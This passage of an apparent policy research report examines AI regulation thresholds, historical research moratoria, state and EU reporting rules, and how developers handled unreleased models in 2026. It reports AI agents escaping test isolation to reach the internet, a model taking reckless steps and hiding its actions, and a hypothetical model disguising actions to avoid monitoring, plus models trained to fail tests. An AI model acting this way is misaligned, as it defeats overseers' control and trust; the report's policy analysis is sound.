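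Tested ability tracks the danger most closely, but it can't be measured until the model exists. Outside evaluators can repeat a test if they have access to the model, but experts may disagree about which tests to trust. A developer can stay below the threshold by testing badly or not at all, and Polinsky and Shavell's work on product risks helps explain the incentive to do so. It could also train a model to fail a particular test while leaving the underlying ability intact. These tricks may cost very little. Removing a dangerous ability could cost more, especially if customers value related skills, but doing so makes the model safer, which is the purpose of the rule.

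All three thresholds are easier to avoid if developers decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that left this decision to the companies and was followed by widespread non-compliance.

### Looking for bunching in AI

No study appears to have measured bunching at any AI threshold. The evidence that developers could avoid these thresholds comes from technical arguments and from other industries.

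It would be difficult to study whether AI developers keep models just below a compute threshold, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose a researcher expects five models just below the threshold and finds seven. That is 40 per cent more than expected, the same excess that Kepler and colleagues found among mergers, but an excess at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Training runs also keep getting larger, so the models from before a rule are a poor guide to what developers would have built without it.

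The researcher would also need to know how much computation each model took to train, which the leading companies have mostly stopped publishing. A regulator that received these figures for models on both sides of the threshold could check whether models cluster just below it. If developers report only the models above the threshold, the regulator won't be able to see such a cluster.

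## What happened when earlier research was paused or banned?

Scientists and governments have occasionally halted a whole line of research. These halts are closer to a pause on AI than the thresholds in finance and merger control, which made some business more expensive but didn't require anyone to stop. In the five cases below, some people stopped work when a rule required it, some moved it somewhere legal, and some continued in secret.

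### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. Nobody knew whether this might create new diseases. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until they understood the dangers better or could contain them. The first type would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They didn't ask for a pause on other experiments, but they urged researchers to think carefully before putting animal genes into bacteria.

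The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed that the work could resume under strict safety rules. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all scientists observed the moratorium. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan knew of no violations.

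Researchers had plenty to gain from the technique. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on it, which eventually earned the universities and the two inventors about $255 million. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), reports that one of the organisers of the Asilomar meeting knew about the application and kept quiet. But the patent would make money only if other people could use the technique openly, so a short halt that reassured the public probably suited the inventors better than secretly breaking it.

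Cook-Deegan thinks researchers complied at first because the danger worried them, and later because a breach could have made the public lose trust in the whole field. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money.

The known breaches came after the NIH had replaced the moratorium with detailed guidelines in 1976. In early 1977, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat genes using a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH's director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan believes they misunderstood the rules at first. One of them destroyed his bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May, the laboratory's directors announced that they had cloned the rat insulin gene but did not mention the breach.

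A journalist at *Science* exposed it in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that other scientists then asked how the group had worked so fast, since a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments. Rivals in a small field can recognise a suspicious result, but here they seem to have voiced their doubts only after the story was published.

The only breach Cook-Deegan considers deliberate took place abroad. In July 1980, the American doctor Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. American rules still applied, because they covered his university's researchers wherever they treated people. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

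### Pauses that only stop the money

On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" experiments, as the NIH told applicants in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). These experiments make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or help them spread through the air between mammals. Routine monitoring of flu viruses could continue, according to the US health department, HHS. Virologists had already agreed to their own year-long halt on similar work with H5N1 bird flu in 2012.

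The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government had a new framework for reviewing such projects (the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives both dates). According to the NIH's director, Francis Collins, cited in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the pause had affected 21 projects already under way, 10 of which received exemptions.

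A funder can check compliance fairly easily, because scientists must describe their experiments to get funding. But the ban covered only federal funding (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*), so a laboratory with private or foreign money could lawfully continue the research without telling the NIH. Collins's figures leave out such laboratories, so they can't show whether any of the work moved to them.

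From 1980, the US government would not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Private clinics continued the research using patients' fees and donations. Cook-Deegan concludes that the government lost the ability to control the research or even monitor it. He had heard of a pregnancy in which a clinic had apparently replaced the mother's mitochondria, small structures with their own DNA, but he didn't know which country it was in.

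The ban on federal funding left the research less visible without anyone breaking the law, because it removed the reviews that would have come with federal money. It can't account for all of the private work, since clinics would have offered IVF to paying patients anyway. Congress also knew that private work would continue, and had decided only that taxpayers shouldn't pay for it.

### The ban that moved nuclear tests underground

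The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test weapons underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. Their stated aim was to stop contaminating the environment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). The National Archives explain that negotiations had taken more than eight years, partly because of technical problems with verification.

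All three countries kept testing underground until the early 1990s. The ban had moved their tests underground, but these tests were legal and often not very secret. Seismometers in other countries can record a large underground explosion, although a small one is harder to tell from an earthquake. Rival governments could therefore still follow many of the tests, even though the public no longer saw these countries' mushroom clouds.

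The treaty resembles an AI rule that applies only when a model is released, because both let work continue lawfully where the public sees less of it. The comparison is weaker for what rivals can see, since seismometers abroad can detect underground nuclear tests but not a company's internal use of a new model.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty required no control posts or on-site inspections, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*. It had little need for them, because wind carries the debris from an atmospheric test across borders, where other governments can detect it, and a country that could legally test underground had little reason to risk a banned test. France and China never signed (*Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*), and both tested openly in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Their tests were easier to see than the underground tests the treaty allowed.

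### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In April 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The two governments had removed on-site verification from the original British draft. Months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including those of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven production plants stood ready in case of war and together could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

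In 1979, anthrax escaped from a weapons laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed people nearby. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but had no confirmation until 1992, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*.

The breakthrough came in 1989, when the director of one of the main research institutes defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg writes that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it existed.

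A reviewer of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* wrote that as many as 65,000 people worked in the programme over its history. Employees who might talk are a serious danger to a company with a secret project, but evidently less so to a police state. Few workers knew the overall plan, and even managers at Biopreparat lacked clearance to learn about high-level decisions. Former weapons scientists also recalled KGB officers telling them at briefings that the United States was doing the same work, which would give anyone who believed it less reason to object.

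The programme began in about 1928 and had been secret for decades before the convention, but the ban made it more secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons work because it was about to become illegal. The government also gave up any chance of using these weapons to deter an enemy, since the enemy would have had to know about them.

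Zilinskas lists several reasons for the expansion. The armed forces wanted to match any new American technology, and ambitious biologists had learned that they could get money for genetics by promising weapons. Soviet leaders also thought they could probably keep the programme secret.

Distrust played a part as well. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but when a Soviet delegation visited one of the former sites in 1972, the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had also used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that secret work was continuing. Leitenberg doubts that the deception influenced the decision. Still, a government that has stopped may find it hard to convince a rival that it has, particularly when neither side allows proper inspections.

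### The gene-edited babies

In 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, began a trial in which he edited human embryos to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. The trial later caused outrage, but the rules at the time were not entirely clear. Cohen reported in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) that regulations in many countries, including China, arguably prohibited such a trial. But a few months before it began, a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Eight couples enrolled, and one woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018.

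He Jiankui's team had only ten members, but his publicist later listed about 60 outsiders who had known about or suspected the trial. Some had objected, including Nobel laureate Craig Mello, who warned that the trial was putting a child's health at risk and asked to hear no more about it. Others encouraged the work or did nothing.

If each of those 60 people had an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities, as in the earlier example of a secret AI project, there was about a 70 per cent chance that at least one would, but the news came out another way. The chances were probably not independent, because the person with the secret chooses whom to tell. He Jiankui kept records of who supported him, and never again confided in one biologist who had told him the idea was "nuts", according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).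 A Stanford doctor who had objected angrily assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of it.

A disclosure rule exposed He Jiankui's trial. He wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires authors to register clinical trials, so on 8 November 2018 he posted the details on a Chinese registry, where a journalist found them. He had been planning to announce the births within months anyway, because he could become famous only by telling people. By contrast, a company that uses a hidden AI model for its own research can benefit without telling anyone.

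In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed the birth of a third edited baby. The court found that he had forged the ethics approvals, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. It remains uncertain who knew about his work. His university said it had known nothing, while the geneticist George Church told Cohen that the Chinese government must have known all along.

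### Why the record is biased

We know about these breaches because somebody discovered them. An undiscovered breach looks just like compliance, which makes breaches seem rarer than they are. But journalists and historians write more about laboratories that break a rule than about those that quietly obey it, because obedience makes a dull story, and this makes breaches seem more common than they are.

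Suppose a government tells 100 laboratories to stop an experiment, and 20 secretly continue. If the government catches five of them, anyone who counts the known breaches will conclude that 5 per cent of laboratories cheated, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If all five become famous, along with only five of the laboratories that seem to have obeyed, anyone who relies on famous cases will conclude that half of them cheated.

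The recombinant DNA moratorium has no known violations, but that record covers only the laboratories outsiders could see. The South Seattle Emerald notes that three of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar hid their links to their country's weapons programme. The programme later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria, work that Berg and colleagues had asked all scientists to postpone. It probably wasn't doing so in 1974, because most Soviet microbiologists didn't yet understand molecular biology, according to Zilinskas. Outsiders can't check this because Russia still keeps the documents secret.

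The time it takes to expose a breach is also misleading, because it is known only for breaches that came out. The San Francisco breach became public after about seven months and the embryo trial after about 20 months. The Soviet programme continued for about 17 years after the convention before the first defector revealed it. The average for all breaches must be longer, by an unknown amount. A breach may also be only partly exposed at first. Nearly two decades after the San Francisco affair, a patent case revealed facts that both official investigations had missed.

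### What went with compliance

Five well-known cases are too few to show which conditions cause people to obey a ban, but they allow a rough comparison with frontier AI.

| Case | Who could do the work | Could rivals or peers notice a breach? | Military value | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research field | Sometimes, from published results | Little recognised in the West | None |
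| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Specialist laboratories | The funder could; others less so | Some | Review of grants |
| Test ban, 1963 | Three signatories, plus France and later China | Yes, from debris | Very high, but underground tests preserved it | None on site |
| Soviet biological weapons | Any state with the skills | Rarely | High | None |
| Gene-edited babies, 2017–18 | Many laboratories and clinics | Only if told | None | Ethics committees, on paper |
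| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | Rarely, for in-house work | High | Limited |

The small number of frontier AI developers is the condition most favourable to a pause. A government would have to deal with only a few companies, just as the test ban's negotiators dealt with only a few states. But having few participants helps only if they can see what the others are doing, and a small team inside one organisation may be easier to hide, as the embryo trial showed.

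Academic biologists could keep track of each other's work because they had to publish to get credit for a discovery, but AI companies can profit without publishing. Staff who change jobs may carry some news between companies, but much less than published experiments would.

Frontier AI's military value also makes a pause less likely to hold. The test ban held even though nuclear weapons were vital to all three signatories, because they could keep developing them through underground tests. The Biological Weapons Convention left no similar legal way to keep developing weapons. A pause that covered military AI would require governments to give up something they value, but exempting military AI risks moving work to the military, as Bostrom warned.

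Inspection is harder to judge because neither treaty provided for on-site visits. The treaties differed in that a forbidden nuclear test was easy to detect, while a forbidden germ laboratory could pass for a vaccine factory. AI training is more like the laboratory because a data centre can use the same chips for legal and illegal work, although its size and electricity demand might help inspectors decide where to look.

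What people can still do lawfully and who funds their work may matter as much. The 1974 moratorium covered two types of experiment for seven months, and its supporters expected to resume the work. Cook-Deegan compares this to racing drivers holding their positions under a caution flag, and says it would have been "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". A short AI pause with a clear end would be more like the 1974 moratorium than an indefinite ban on superintelligence would. Most of the biologists in 1974 needed the NIH's money, but frontier AI companies raise theirs from investors and customers, so a government can't stop them by withholding grants.

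## Which AI rules reach a model that is never released?

Governments can require AI companies to report what they are doing, even if those companies don't depend on grants that governments could withhold. By December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier models. New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and six companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. Most of these rules at least partly cover models that a developer keeps in-house, but the strictest reporting duties tend to begin at release.

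### When training starts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Post-training counts toward that threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by moving work to a later stage of training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

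SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it adds, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. But the company sets the capability thresholds itself. The framework also covers its models in general, so readers learn how the company would treat a dangerous unreleased model, but not whether it has one. The law doesn't require the company to tell anyone that it has started a training run.

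New York's RAISE Act adds a register of companies. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without first filing a statement with a new state office. Registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2027. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

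The EU's threshold is ten times lower. As adopted in 2024, its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. This duty could alert a regulator to a particular model before anyone uses it, but it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

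### When staff use the model

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that gives a model only to its own staff hasn't deployed it. A large developer must still explain in its framework how it reviews the risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

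The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

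Only officials with a specific need may read these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a public records request. The California Legislature justified this by arguing that disclosure could threaten public safety.

SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. The developer doesn't have to name the models it uses, state how capable they are or attach the assessments. A company with six unreleased models could apparently describe the risks of all six together, and the office might not notice if the company added a seventh. A developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

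New York is slightly stricter, because its office has to agree to a different schedule. It may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's law expressly allows officials to share only incident reports and reports from employees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators to send reports to other states.

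### When the company releases it

California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a model by the time it releases the model, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets or information that would endanger security, but where possible it must explain what kind of information it removed and why. New York's requirements are the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

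The public report is about one identified model, while the confidential summary can cover all the models that staff use. As a result, the public may learn more about a model on its release day than the regulator learned in the months when staff were using it. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule should deter a company from lying in either document, but it is harder to enforce against a summary that is merely vague.

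The public report must include the release date, but it doesn't have to include the dates when training ended or staff began using the model. So even after release, outsiders can't use the report to work out how long a model stayed in-house.

### When something goes wrong

A developer must report a serious incident whether or not it has released the model. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include whether the incident involved internal use.

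The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers stolen or altered weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone is hurt or killed as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

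OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the last part could be hard to apply. Narayan explains that OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the models deceived their developer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. Lawyers could still dispute whether finding an unintended way to communicate counts as deceiving OpenAI, and whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

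The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, also requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The table shows the main reporting duties.

| Rule | Threshold | Trigger | What the developer reports | Who sees it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Crossing the threshold | The model's existence | Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
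| EU Code | Same | Placing on the market | Detailed report on the model | Commission | By release | Same, for breaches of the Act |
| EU Code | Same | Serious incident | The incident | Commission | 2 to 15 days | Same, for breaches of the Act |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500m revenue | Internal use | Summary of risk assessments | State emergency office | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | $1m per violation |
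| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more detail above $500m | Release | Report on the model | Public | By release | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Serious incident | The incident | State emergency office | 15 days | $1m per violation, large developers only |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500m revenue | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | The company's identity and owners | State office; public, except for contact details | Before the activity; renewed every two years | $1,000 a day |
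| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | Internal use, release or incident | As SB 53 | State office, or the public at release | As SB 53, but 72 hours for incidents | $1m, then $3m for each later violation; large developers only |
| White House accord | Six signatories | None | Results of internal and outside audits | Not specified in law | Auditors to be hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A single California penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Missing four quarterly summaries could cost up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. Under the EU Act, a company with $2 billion in revenue could be fined up to $60 million.

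Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. It includes internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the accord covers protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, which is a danger before release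 as well as after. In December, Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Until then, it is hard to tell how closely an auditor would look at unreleased models.

### Does the EU Act already cover internal use?

On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start at release, because the Act's scope article mentions such models only in connection with "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) sets out a wider reading, on which the Act already covers most internal use.

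The wider reading depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other software. The Act also applies to systems that a company puts into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use". Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually work with a model through a coding tool or other software, so this reading would cover most models in regular internal use.

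The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a developer might argue that it uses the model only for research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers systems such as those built for safety experiments, but not AI used to speed up commercial development. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system enters service, but on the wider reading that exemption ends once staff rely on the system for their work.

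The wider reading seems reasonable, but it could be challenged. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a frontier company could describe much of its internal work that way. However, Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Kwon and Casper note that the boundaries remain untested. Even on the wider reading, the company has to use the system in the EU for the Act to apply, so a model used only by staff in California could remain outside it.

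Which reading applies also affects how much the regulator learns. Kwon and Casper expect it to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures for internal models, because the Code requires a detailed report only when a company places a model on the market. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company arguably owes the detailed report as well.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January 2026

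Kwon and Casper examined these EU and state rules as they stood in January 2026, together with a proposed US federal law. They found three gaps in how the rules treat internal deployment: the scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed moments, and regulators depend on what companies tell them.

In California and New York, the scope is unclear mainly because neither law defines "extensively". A developer could reasonably apply the word to a model that 1,000 employees use every day, but it is less clear whether it covers one that ten researchers use to run thousands of experiments. California's reporting website, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, repeats the duty to submit summaries without explaining what counts as internal use. The state is collecting suggestions on its definitions, but the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page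 lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's office could settle the question there because it can make detailed rules.

Until regulators define the scope, companies can choose their own interpretation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones. For internal models, it addresses risks that arise when a model gets around oversight, which SB 53 mentions as only one example of the risks from internal use. An employee using an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon would be a different risk. OpenAI's separate safety policy, which in places goes beyond its legal duties, may cover that case.

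SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A model built for the military could therefore be partly outside the law, which is a smaller version of the national security exemption that worried Bostrom.

Assessing an internal model at fixed moments works badly because the model can change continuously. Staff may give it new tools, train it on the company's code or connect it to other models. The EU Code calls for a new assessment when such changes are material, while the American laws let developers set their own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. Suppose a company treats only a five-point rise in a test score as material, and weekly improvements each add one point. After 13 weeks the model has gained 13 points, but this triggers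 no new assessment unless the company adds the changes together. New York can reject an unsuitable reporting schedule, which helps a little but doesn't prevent this.

The third gap is probably the most serious. Users, researchers and competitors can find problems in a released model and alert the regulator. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper argue, the regulator depends almost entirely on the developer for this information. The proposed federal law would let officials request a company's code, training data and weights, but they can't easily do that for a model they don't know exists. By comparison, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies have to submit their plans before they begin clinical trials.

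Employees could fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. New York left whistleblower protections and outside audits out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's audits and the White House accord could give outsiders more direct access, but the audits are more than a year away and the accord is voluntary. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent audits in New York too.

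A regulator also needs people who can understand the reports. New York's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The law requires large developers to pay the office's running costs, so a shortage of state money needn't keep it small.

### A model kept in-house for a year

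Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On 1 January 2027, employees in California, New York and Dublin start using it to write code and run experiments. The company has signed the EU Code and the White House accord, and it doesn't release the model during 2027.

On the first day, anyone can read the company's safety framework and find its name on New York's register, but neither reveals the new model. If the company keeps to the normal schedule, it sends California and New York their first confidential summaries by the end of March. These should describe the catastrophic risks the company sees in its internal use of AI, but they may not reveal that it has started using a new model, or that this model is more capable than anything on sale.

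Under the wider reading of the EU Act, the Commission learns of the model by mid-January at the latest, because staff in Dublin are using it. The Commission can then ask for more information. Under the narrow reading, it may learn nothing about the model all year unless there is a serious incident.

Now suppose the company discovers on 2 August that the model has been disguising its actions to avoid monitoring, in a way that meets the states' definition of a serious incident. It must report this to New York by 5 August and to California by 17 August. Both states then learn that the incident involved internal use. The public may eventually see the incident reflected in annual reports, which California must produce from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, but these contain only anonymised and combined information.

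| Rules | What the regulator learns in 2027 | What the public learns in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Risks of internal use from about March; the incident by 17 August | The company's general safety framework |
| New York | The same risks from about March; the incident by 5 August | The framework and the company's place on the register |
| EU, wider reading | The model's existence by mid-January; the incident within 15 days if the Code's definition covers it | Nothing specific to the model |
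| EU, narrow reading | Possibly only the incident | Nothing specific to the model |
| Illinois | Nothing from its yearly audits, which start in 2028 | Nothing from those audits |
| White House accord | Whatever the company or its auditors choose to share | Whatever the company or its auditors choose to publish |

Regulators know more about this model than they would without the rules, but the public knows little more. The rules are unlikely to be the reason the company kept the model in-house. A large developer has to assess catastrophic risks under its framework whether or not it releases the model, so keeping the model private lets it avoid little more than the work and embarrassment of publishing the results.

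If the company were instead a start-up with wealthy investors and no sales, it would not be a "large" developer, so California and New York would not require it to publish a framework, register or provide summaries of internal use. It would still have to report the August incident, but neither state could impose its civil penalty if the company failed to do so.

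## What have AI developers done after reaching a threshold or pausing?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld several working models from the public during 2026, and OpenAI stopped parts of its research more than once. Both companies published dated accounts of some of these decisions, so we can work out what stopped, what continued and how soon outsiders heard. The accounts cover only two developers, and each company chose what to include.

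### A model that Anthropic decided not to release

The most exact dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Because early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems before giving it to staff widely. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a check. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and said it would not make the model generally available.

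Mythos could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic thought these skills would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had them, so it gave the model to a few partners that maintain important software and let them use it only for cybersecurity. Outside testers, including government organisations, also examined it.

Anthropic's own staff had much more freedom to use the model. According to a passage of the card reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, they came to use it "quite broadly", often giving it more access, with less human involvement, than they had allowed earlier models. On rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it sometimes seemed to hide what they had done.

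A threshold didn't cause this, although it looks like the outcome that critics of capability thresholds predict. Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, did not require it to hold Mythos back. In February, the month staff began using the model, the company had also softened an earlier commitment to pause development over dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

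Anthropic's policy did affect what the public could read. It requires the company to publish a discussion of how risks have changed when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The Mythos system card was the first Anthropic had published for a model without a general commercial release. In it, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and that Mythos had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, although it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. People without access to Mythos could not check either conclusion.

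### Restrictions from the US government

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

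Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of them and had a more limited release. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for the restricted models and future ones, and report malicious activity. These commitments could give the government more information about Anthropic's next model.

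The order limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building new ones. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from late June, suggests that the order may have delayed some internal use but did not delay development. Unlike most limits on release, the order also restricted use inside the company, because foreign staff lost access, though American staff could lawfully carry on.

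OpenAI faced a similar restriction in the same month. At the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote on X on 26 June. Sobhan describes a request, but Nolan writes that officials made OpenAI do this. A company can in principle refuse a request, but OpenAI received this one at about the time the government was showing, in Anthropic's case, that it could order restrictions.

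In both cases, people outside the companies knew that the models existed and why they couldn't use them, though they lost the chance to test the models themselves, which matters a good deal to independent researchers.

### OpenAI reaches its "Critical" threshold

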